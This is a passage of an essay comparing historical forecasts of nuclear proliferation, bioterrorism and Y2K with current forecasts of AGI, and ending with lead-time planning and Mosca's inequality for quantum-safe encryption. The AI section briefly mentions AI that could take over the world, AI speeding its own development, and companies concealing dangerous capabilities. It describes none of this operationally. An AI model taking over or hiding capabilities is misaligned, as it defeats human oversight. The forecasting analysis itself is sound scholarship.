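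By the end of 1975 only China and India had joined the four countries that had tested a nuclear device. Including Israel, which has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, there were seven nuclear states. Other forecasters overestimated by more. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that the number of nuclear states could reach 32 by 1995. Yusuf calculates that if every country that was ever a leading suspect had built a bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers in 2009. Of the many countries on the lists, he counts eight that built one.

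Most of these forecasters estimated which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. Canada is the clearest example. Beaton and John Maddox judged in 1962 that it had been able to build one since 1957, but it never did.

A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. McNamara also rated how much each one wanted them:

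- China's motivation was high, and Israel's moderate to high. Both built nuclear weapons.
- West Germany's was moderate, and it did not.
- For Sweden, India, Australia, Japan and South Africa it was low or unclear. India and South Africa eventually built them.

The ratings were a better guide than the list alone, although McNamara rated Egypt as highly as Israel, and Egypt never built a bomb. Kennedy left the ratings out when he spoke to the press.

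Institutional interest explains less here, because independent experts were generally more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies, and Yusuf found no sign that the agencies altered their estimates to suit government policy. Forecasters of both kinds reacted strongly to recent events. In 1966 the agencies thought only India was in a position to go nuclear in the next several years. In 1975, the year after India's test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, later built weapons. Forecasters who share the same assumptions can make the same error even if none of them profits from it. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials shared a single picture of how nuclear weapons spread, which limited the policies they could imagine.

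#### Did treaties and pressure slow the spread?

Kennedy's defenders can say that the world avoided 25 nuclear states because governments acted on his warning. Later in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Yusuf thinks the intelligence forecasts may have encouraged Kennedy and his successor to pursue arms control.

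Forecasts made before the treaties allow a partial test of the treaties' effect. In 1960 the CIA named Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium as countries that could develop nuclear weapons but showed no interest in doing so. None of them developed any. Since they already lacked interest, the treaties can't explain much of this outcome, although they may have helped to keep these countries uninterested.

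The good record of the NPT's members is also weaker evidence for the treaty's effect than it looks. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and only North Korea has left. Countries that wanted a bomb had a reason to stay out, so the members would probably have built fewer bombs than the non-members even if the treaty had no effect. India's first test came seven years after the date the agencies predicted in 1966, and since India was never a member, something other than the treaty must account for the delay.

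American security guarantees are a stronger explanation. The 1960 estimate predicted that allies would not build nuclear weapons as long as they believed the United States would defend them, and West Germany and Japan, two of the most prominent candidates, did not build any. But the alliances already existed when Kennedy gave his warning, and Sweden, which did not belong to one, built no nuclear weapons either.

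The best evidence would come from governments that started a weapons programme and then dropped it, if their records showed what they feared losing. Few governments did this, because most of the countries on the lists never started a programme. Treaties, guarantees and pressure probably stopped or delayed some programmes, but they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between Kennedy's figure of 15 to 25 nuclear powers and the actual seven.

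### Terrorism and engineered disease

In *World at Risk* (December 2008), the WMD Commission, which the US Congress had set up, forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013 "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. According to the Arms Control Association, the forecast attracted more attention and criticism than the commission's 15 recommendations. ASIS's *Nuclear Threat* (2009) reports that several experts at a counterterrorism conference doubted the risk was so high.

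No terrorist attack with a nuclear or biological weapon is known to have caused mass casualties in those five years. This is only mild evidence against the forecast, because five years without such an attack are about twice as likely if the true five-year chance was 5% as if it was the forecast 50%. The forecast also set no minimum number of victims, so it is unclear whether a poisoned letter that killed nobody would have counted.

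In this case, groups seem to have lacked capability more than will. After the attacks of September 2001, American reporters learned that al-Qaeda had contacted at least ten Pakistani nuclear scientists, so at least one group was interested. In 1975, however, the CIA had argued that any group organised enough to get a nuclear weapon would also be wary of public opinion, and so unlikely to set one off. Evidence of failed attempts would suggest that groups lacked capability, while finding capable groups that never tried would support the CIA's view. The commissioners wanted governments to act and later won an extension of their own work, so they had something to gain from raising alarm, but that would also have been true if the danger had been real.

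Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, offered a public bet that one case of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. He expected thousands or even millions of people to have the necessary skills by 2020, and doubted that any regulation could control them all. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity. Pinker argued that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a small fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a disease.

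Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties. Anyone could check that number, but the cause was much harder to establish. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depends on whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. Rees and Pinker agreed in January 2021 to postpone settlement, even though most experts favoured an animal origin, as they explain in their joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). By June they thought the bet might never be settled. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, expects that Rees will have to pay and thinks that would be the wrong result.

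If the virus came from a laboratory, Rees's forecast was not too early. If it came from an animal, Pinker's argument explains why there was no attack but not why there was no accident, because accidents don't require malice. Pathogens do escape from laboratories, as in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease spread from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey to British livestock. Warnings had some effect on the danger, because in 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though it relaxed the ban in 2017.

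### Warnings that defeat themselves

Kennedy and the 2008 commission both used the word "unless" to make their forecasts conditional. Such a warning can succeed by prompting people to prevent the disaster it predicts. The condition can also protect a bad forecast, because whenever the disaster fails to arrive, the forecaster can say that people acted in time. This problem arises in the dispute over the "Y2K bug", a fault in how computers stored dates that some people expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. Pinker lists Y2K among doomsday predictions that proved false, but programmers had spent years repairing software before the date. Comparing organisations that made the repairs with similar ones that did not would help settle the dispute.

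A forecaster can avoid most of the difficulty by giving two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't, and by saying beforehand what would count as acting. Kennedy's forecast shows why that definition is needed. It is unclear whether his "unless" was satisfied, because he wanted a treaty that ended testing, but the one he got still allowed underground tests, and India tested its first device underground.

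### Why lists of surprises mislead

People who collect famous technological surprises start with events that happened, such as the discovery of fission or the Soviet test, and look up what experts had said beforehand. The mistakes they find are therefore all by experts who expected the event too late or not at all. This method misses false alarms because there is no event to look up.

Even a well-calibrated forecaster would look bad on a list of only the dangers that arrived. Suppose she gives each of 100 dangers a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and ten arrive. Her forecasts matched how often the dangers arrived, but a historian who studies only those ten will find that she called every one of them unlikely.

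Yusuf's own table of American forecasts of first nuclear tests has this bias. It can include only countries that did test, so it omits the forecasts for Sweden, Japan and West Germany. Without them, the record looks fairly balanced. Of the seven forecasts listed for the Soviet Union, China and India, three were too late, two were about right and two were too early. A fair list would start from the forecasts rather than the tests, and would also include cases such as the early predictions of human-level AI.

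Lists of failed doomsday predictions have the opposite bias. Pinker notes that all such predictions have proved false, but nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

### What false alarms cost

Yusuf thinks exaggerated forecasts of Soviet strength gave American officials a reason to build a much larger nuclear arsenal than they needed to deter an attack. He also thinks *NSC 68*, which forecast 200 Soviet bombs by 1954, contributed greatly to President Truman's military build-up. The cost of the excess is hard to estimate, because the United States would have built many of the weapons anyway.

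A military response can also increase the danger. US intelligence agencies wrote in September 1961 that the growing number of protected American missile sites would influence how many missiles the Soviets built. If Americans built those sites partly because of a missile gap that did not exist, the false alarm helped produce the larger Soviet force they had feared.

Forecasters can lose credibility when they correct a forecast that predicted danger too early. In 1959 the American defence secretary told Congress that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap. A week later, senators asked Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, why the intelligence agencies had changed how they measured the threat, in what Parkinson and Potter call the roughest of the missile-gap hearings. The senators were sceptical of the new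 figures, although they were closer to the truth.

Defenders of such forecasts usually reply that a missed catastrophe may do far more harm than many false alarms. Rees argues that rare, extreme events account for most of the total risk in biotechnology, so a long run of good years is weak evidence that the risk is low. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that the spread of nuclear weapons has so far been more harmful than people assume from the lack of nuclear attacks since 1945.

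The reply holds when a precaution costs less than the damage it is expected to prevent. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would halve the damage from a $200 billion disaster. It would save $100 billion if the disaster came, so it is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. At a chance of 2%, a government should buy it even though the alarm will prove false 49 times out of 50.

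The calculation assumes that the precaution doesn't make the disaster more likely and that people will still listen to the next warning. Extra missiles make the disaster more likely if the other side responds by building more. Kennedy's forecast was also much too high, but the treaty he wanted would have carried less of that risk. Some precautions are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Rees and Pinker disagreed about the chance of a man-made epidemic, but they agreed that the world had been underprepared for Covid-19 whatever its origin. Better preparation for either a natural or a man-made epidemic would have helped with the other.

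## How forecasts of advanced AI are made and how they compare

Historians can score the forecasts in the earlier sections because the dates have passed, but nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI or of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Readers can assess these forecasts only by checking what event each one is about, how the forecasters arrived at the date, and how well similar people have done on smaller questions.

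Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers checked and revised the text. They conclude that different definitions account for much of the disagreement over dates. But people in the same organisation who look at the same data also reach very different conclusions.

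### Expert surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when they expect machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It combines their answers into one curve of probability over time. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and it analysed 1,580 replies. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the date when the curve reaches 50% in each round.

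| Survey | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The Americans who kept saying "five years" in the 1940s pushed their date back as each year passed. The AI researchers moved theirs closer, so they were at least responding to something other than the passage of time. Their combined forecast also covers a very wide range of dates. In the 2023 round, it reached 10% in 2027 and 50% only in 2047.

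The answers depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than their date for a machine that does every task better and more cheaply. Such a machine could presumably also do every job, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording, though the researchers who ran the survey say they are unsure of the reason. Only about 10% of the people they contacted replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

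The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel's definition of AGI is AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. In April and May 2026, the experts' median date was 2050. According to the institute's June summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the median's 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median without the assumption would be later.

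### Extending the trend in task length

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI system attempt the same tasks alone. The system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters can calculate how fast the horizon has grown across successive systems and extend the trend.

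METR's test is now almost too easy to measure the best systems. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems can do almost all of it. That spring Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

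The growth rate is disputed too. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, puts it at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the two rates give quite different dates:

| Time horizon | At tenfold a year | At threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
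| A working year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2030 |

It is still uncertain which row of the table matters. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, considers it unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people. The CIA's analysts were almost right about the interval between a Soviet reactor and a bomb but counted from the wrong starting point. AI forecasters, by contrast, know roughly how capable AI systems are now and how fast they are improving, but not how much more they need to improve.

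### Models of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project therefore gives most weight to a different measure, "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. It uses this to forecast an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the calculation, with the estimates that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, gave in August 2026, goes like this:

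1. AI makes programmers about 2 times as fast. An uplift of 1 would mean no help at all, so the part due to AI is 1.
2. That part doubles every five months.
3. The Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, so the part due to AI has to grow from 1 to 19.
4. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028.

The full model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up programming, and therefore the research that produces better AI. It also accounts for changes in the supply of computing power and researchers.

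Nobody has measured today's uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible value, while a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Other things being equal, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030, and 4 moves it to the autumn of 2027. Staff surveys may be unreliable, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

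The project also forecasts the Automated Coder from METR's time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results before choosing, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

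Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, adjust the model's output to allow for what it leaves out. An earlier model had put a similar milestone in December 2028, but Lifland said 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. With Halstead's inputs, the current model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

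In November 2026, the group changed its forecasts to much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a Superhuman AI Researcher, which roughly means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it entirely than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%. By November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

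The forecasters changed their minds largely because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up research far less than the forecasters now assume, so their new forecast depends heavily on one rough estimate of one company. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubted that any would change their main conclusions.

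Nine days later, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the military news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" introduces the earliest plausible date, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the most likely one.

### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, people predict when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a system has to pass several cognitive and robotics tests. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), one test is a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio in which judges try to tell the system from a human. Metaculus publishes the median forecast, giving more weight to recent ones.

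In 2020 the median date for AGI on the site was around 2070. It was mid-2030 in February 2025, about 2033 in early 2026 and October 2032 in July 2026. The median moved more than two years later between February 2025 and early 2026, either because forecasters came to expect AGI later or because a different group of people was answering.

Metaculus forecasters have a good record on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether that skill carries over to a question like this one. Sarma and colleagues also think platforms tend to give earlier dates than surveys because a platform question needs a test that somebody can check, and a system may pass the test well before it can do everything people mean by AGI. The words "publicly announce" could instead make the forecast later, because a company could build the system without announcing it.

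### Complete forecasts and the newest figures

Individual forecasters' medians can be many years apart even when their forecasts largely overlap. In March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought divides this forecast by American presidential terms, giving a 28% chance by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, with the remaining 24% spread over later dates.

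Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. In July 2026 he gave the same median and much the same interval. Kokotajlo expects his event eight years before Ord expects his, but both think their events could come before 2030 or after 2050.

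The table gives the latest figures from each method and from the two individuals.

| Forecast | Event | 50% date | Other points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | 2098 if asked about all occupations | Portfolio |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Better than the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 | Lee and the institute |
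| Extrapolation from METR data, early 2026 | AGI | About 2029 | Expects the trend to slow | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 ("likely") | Assumes no deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | System that passes set cognitive and robotics tests | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters | Metaculus |
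| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
| Ord, March 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 80% interval from about 2029 to about 2126 | Forethought |

The 50% dates run from 2027 to 2050, but no two rows describe the same event, except perhaps loosely. An AI that replaces researchers inside one company could exist years before AI that outperforms most professionals at an affordable price, so the AI Futures group and the institute's experts could both be right. Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Kokotajlo's median is twenty years earlier than the institute's for an event that is at least as demanding in most respects.

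### The record so far

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 AI predictions, which found that experts tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, and that their forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

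More recent reviews of AI forecasts have found errors in both directions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses, all for predicting events too early. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at forecasts of the previous eighteen months and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

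The two tallies conflict less than they seem to. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Forecasters can also expect AI to pass a test later than it does, yet expect people to rely on it sooner than they do. Three of the ledger's four misses were about ordinary use: AI would replace radiologists, write 90% of code and join the workforce. Its one hit was a gold-medal score at a mathematics contest for school students.

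Test scores can also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to general ability. In one study that Sarma and colleagues cite, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in a well-known test 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen the questions before. So the experts may have underestimated progress on benchmarks more than progress towards AGI.

The best-known forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they finished, 2027 was earlier than his median, but many news outlets still reported it as a firm prediction. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the team judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. In August they put it at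 70 to 90%. By November they thought AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. The team grades its own work using measures it chose, so an outsider might have scored it differently, but it gave specific dates and published unfavourable results.

### Comparison with the atomic estimates

Gordin thinks the Americans who forecast the Soviet bomb had a much easier problem than AI forecasters do, since they were watching one rival build one technology they already understood. Even so, people in the 1940s meant several different things by "having the bomb", and the term "AGI" is vaguer still. Lee points out that in October 2026 an investor's annual *State of AI Report* ended its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and didn't define the term, although the report scores its own predictions every year. In February an article in Nature had argued that existing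 systems already qualify. Ord compares the term to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb into it, but once they get close they can't say exactly where it begins. On this view, "AGI" was precise enough for a forecast made in 2016 but is becoming less useful now.

More organisations are trying to build AGI than were trying to build the second atomic bomb. Four companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. Independent attempts would make a very late arrival less likely, as parallel routes did for the American bomb. But the leading companies all rely on training large neural networks with ever more computing power, so in this respect their attempts are closer to one than to several. If that approach is not enough, it will fail for all of them at about the same time.

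Companies now hold the kind of secret information that governments held in the 1940s. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research is in internal records that outsiders can't see. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is a partial exception, and the November revision shows how much one look at a company's internal information can change a forecast.

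Among the Americans, people with more secret information tended to predict later dates, but in AI, people with more inside information mostly predict earlier ones. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month earlier, AI Impacts had got its estimate of 2042 from researchers who mostly worked elsewhere. One exception is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024 when he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and possibly much longer.

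Vannevar Bush in 1942 or the MAUD Committee in 1941 may be a better comparison for Amodei than Groves. Like them, Amodei is forecasting his own project, whereas Groves was forecasting a rival's and knew best how hard his own had been. Bush and the committee predicted the bomb about 6 to 19 months too early, an error similar in size to the one Todd finds among AI company heads. This resemblance makes the companies' forecasts more credible only if AGI turns out to be an engineering problem of a kind that people already know how to solve, as the bomb largely was by 1942.

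The heads of AI companies also have a financial interest in predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, since this helps them raise money. Large technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, but this is not clearly independent evidence that it is near. Many of the firms that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, and some may be spending mainly because they are afraid of falling behind. Forecasters who worry about AI, or who make money from scepticism about it, have interests of their own.

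The Soviet case shows that a developer may have reasons to exaggerate its progress or to hide it. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the secret of the atomic bomb "has long ceased to be a secret", nearly two years before the first Soviet test. Gordin explains that the Soviets had reason to claim a bomb early, to deter an attack, and to keep quiet once they had one but did not yet have a stockpile. An AI company might likewise exaggerate what it will soon have while raising money, then say less about a system that would alarm regulators or help competitors.

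### Where the comparison breaks down

A company may have an AI system with a dangerous ability for months before anyone outside knows, since AI has no equivalent of the debris that let outsiders detect the first Soviet nuclear test. The company's own staff may not be sure the system has the ability, because laboratory tests don't reliably show what a system can do in the world.

After Hiroshima, forecasters also knew that a bomb would work, whereas nobody knows whether present methods are enough for AGI. Some researchers expect that more computing power, more data and gradual improvements will be enough. Others, including LeCun, think current language models lack abilities such as planning and an understanding of the physical world, and that AGI needs a new approach. This puts AI forecasters closer to the physicists of 1940 than to the Americans who forecast the Soviet bomb. If AGI does need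 a new approach, forecasters have to estimate when somebody will think of it, as the General Advisory Committee had to do with the hydrogen bomb.

The largest difference is that AI may speed up its own development, whereas plutonium does not help physicists design the next reactor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the two are comparable in size, total research effort would grow far faster than before, and advanced AI would arrive earlier than forecasters had predicted from past trends.

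Sarma and colleagues describe three views of what would follow:

- The acceleration would be continuous and visible, with AI speeding up research slightly, then moderately, then dramatically over several years.
- AI companies would compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps before outsiders noticed.
- Shortages of computing hardware, data or new ideas would hold progress back, so that a decade or more might pass between fully automated research and AI far beyond human ability.

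The evidence so far does not settle whether automating research would speed up AI progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, companies might need rapid automation just to maintain the present pace. The forecasters who model the question most closely are also unsure. Halstead gave equal weight to a maximum of two years, five years, ten years and no maximum for the time between an Automated Coder and AI as good as the top experts.

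Some critics reject the comparison with the bomb. They argue that AGI will not arrive on a particular day, because AI systems can be expert programmers and still fail at simple physical reasoning. A date for "the arrival of AGI" would then be meaningless, unlike a date for the first Soviet test. Sarma and colleagues reply that the date is meaningful if AGI is defined as doing every task at the level of a human expert. They accept that partial progress is hard to interpret, since a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or very far from it.

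Other critics think electricity is a better comparison. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful technologies take decades to change an economy because firms, laws and habits have to change too. American factories began using electricity two to four decades before their productivity rose much. If AI follows the same course, governments will have much longer to adapt than the forecasts in the table imply. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which suggests software can spread faster, though signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory.

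The electricity comparison applies better to jobs and growth than to weapons. A single group could misuse an AI system that helps to design a disease or break into computer networks, even if most firms had never adopted it. AI could also become capable of either before it reaches AGI under any of the definitions in the table, which is one reason several AI companies set safety thresholds for particular abilities rather than for AGI. American planners in 1950 expected the danger they feared most to come years after the first Soviet test, whereas a particular danger from AI may come before the milestone that most people are forecasting.

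## Planning for the earliest plausible date

Most protective measures take years, so governments have to decide when to start while they are still uncertain when the danger will arrive. They can use a short calculation to compare the forecast with the lead time.

Suppose a measure takes L years to put in place, and the onset of the danger would cost D if the measure were not ready. Let F(t) be the chance that onset has come by year t. If work starts now, the measure will be ready in year L, and the expected loss (the damage multiplied by its probability) is D × F(L). If work starts w years from now, the expected loss is D × F(L + w). Waiting therefore adds:

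D × [F(L + w) − F(L)]

Work on a measure should begin now if the expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected savings. Waiting saves interest on the money, and it saves the whole cost if people learn in the meantime that the measure is useless or unnecessary.

The invented panel's forecast can serve as F if its threshold event, the first successful test, is also the onset. Suppose the measure takes 8 years and costs $20 billion, and being unprepared would cost $100 billion. The chance of onset is 35% by year 8 and 40% by year 9, so waiting a year to start adds 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion, to the expected loss. Delaying the spending by a year saves only $0.8 billion at 4% interest, so a government should start now. If it aimed to be ready at the median date, it would start in year 4, which would add $15 billion to the expected loss and save about $3 billion.

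| Plan | Ready in | Chance of being unready at onset |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, 8-year lead time | Year 8 | 35% |
| Start in year 4, 8-year lead time | Year 12 | 50% |
| Start now, lead time cut to 3 years | Year 3 | 10% |

Discounting the damage at the same 4% would reduce the $5 billion to about $3.6 billion, which doesn't change the answer. The other figures in this example use undiscounted damage.

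An eight-year measure has a 35% chance of coming too late even if it starts now. No choice of start date can lower that 35%, so it doesn't affect the comparison between starting now and waiting. That comparison depends on the chance of onset in the years just after the measure would be ready. In the panel's forecast, a year's delay raises the expected loss by 5% of D for measures with lead times of two to nine years, but by only 1% of D for a measure that takes twenty years, because the panel thinks onset in year 21 is much less likely than onset in year 9.

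The calculation assumes that the measure is worth having at some point. In this case it is, because there is a 55% chance that onset comes between year 8 and year 40, when the finished measure would prevent the loss. The measure is therefore worth about $55 billion, or roughly half that with discounting, and it costs $20 billion. The formula also assumes that the loss D comes all at once. If the harm builds up gradually, a measure that is ready a year after onset still prevents most of it, and delay costs less than the formula gives.

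Allowing for breakthroughs at a rate of 1% a year raises the chance of being unready in year 8 from 35% to 40%, but raises the cost of waiting a year only from $5 billion to $5.2 billion. The possibility of surprises is therefore a stronger reason to shorten the lead time than to start earlier.

### Shorter lead times and interim measures

The panel's earliest plausible date is year 3. A measure that takes eight years would have had to start five years before the panel made its forecast to be ready by then. Planners often can't literally plan for the earliest plausible date, so they have to look for something faster.

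Each year cut from the lead time is worth as much as starting a year earlier. Cutting it from eight years to three reduces the chance of being unready by 25 percentage points, so is worth up to $25 billion. A government can often shorten a lead time cheaply by doing the slow early steps in advance, such as finishing designs, choosing sites and training staff, and leaving expensive construction until later. The Finletter commission's early aircraft orders did some of this, since they were meant partly to keep a trained workforce together.

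The other possibility is a cruder measure that works sooner. One that was ready in year 3 and halved the damage would help if onset came between years 3 and 8, before the full measure was finished. The panel gives those years a 25% chance, so the crude measure is worth up to $12.5 billion even though the government would replace it after five years. Neither approach helps if onset comes before year 3, which leaves a 10% chance of disaster. Rabi objected when Fermi described a 10% chance as remote.

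### Quantum computers and Mosca's inequality

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. Related methods produce digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message or a software update. The most common systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA is secure because nobody knows a fast way to factor a very large number on an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem that is also hard for ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly.

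Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break widely used encryption. But an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has one, a tactic that security officials call "harvest now, decrypt later". The defense is post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms that run on ordinary computers and should withstand attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for these algorithms in August 2024.

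Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations with long-term secrets need to switch sooner than others. Mosca's inequality expresses this with three numbers:

- x is how many years the data must stay secret
- y is how many years the organisation needs to migrate to new encryption
- z is how many years remain until somebody has the machine

The organisation sends its last vulnerable message in year y, and that message must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y is greater than z, an adversary who recorded the message will be able to read it before then. The lead time L in the rule above is therefore x + y for secrets but roughly y for signatures, since an attacker can forge signatures only once the machine exists.

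If z is a forecast rather than a single value, the inequality gives a probability. If the invented panel had been forecasting this machine, a message sent today that had to stay secret for ten years would have a 45% chance of exposure, provided somebody had recorded it. Each year of delay adds another year's messages to the adversary's collection, and no later upgrade can protect them.

#### Official deadlines

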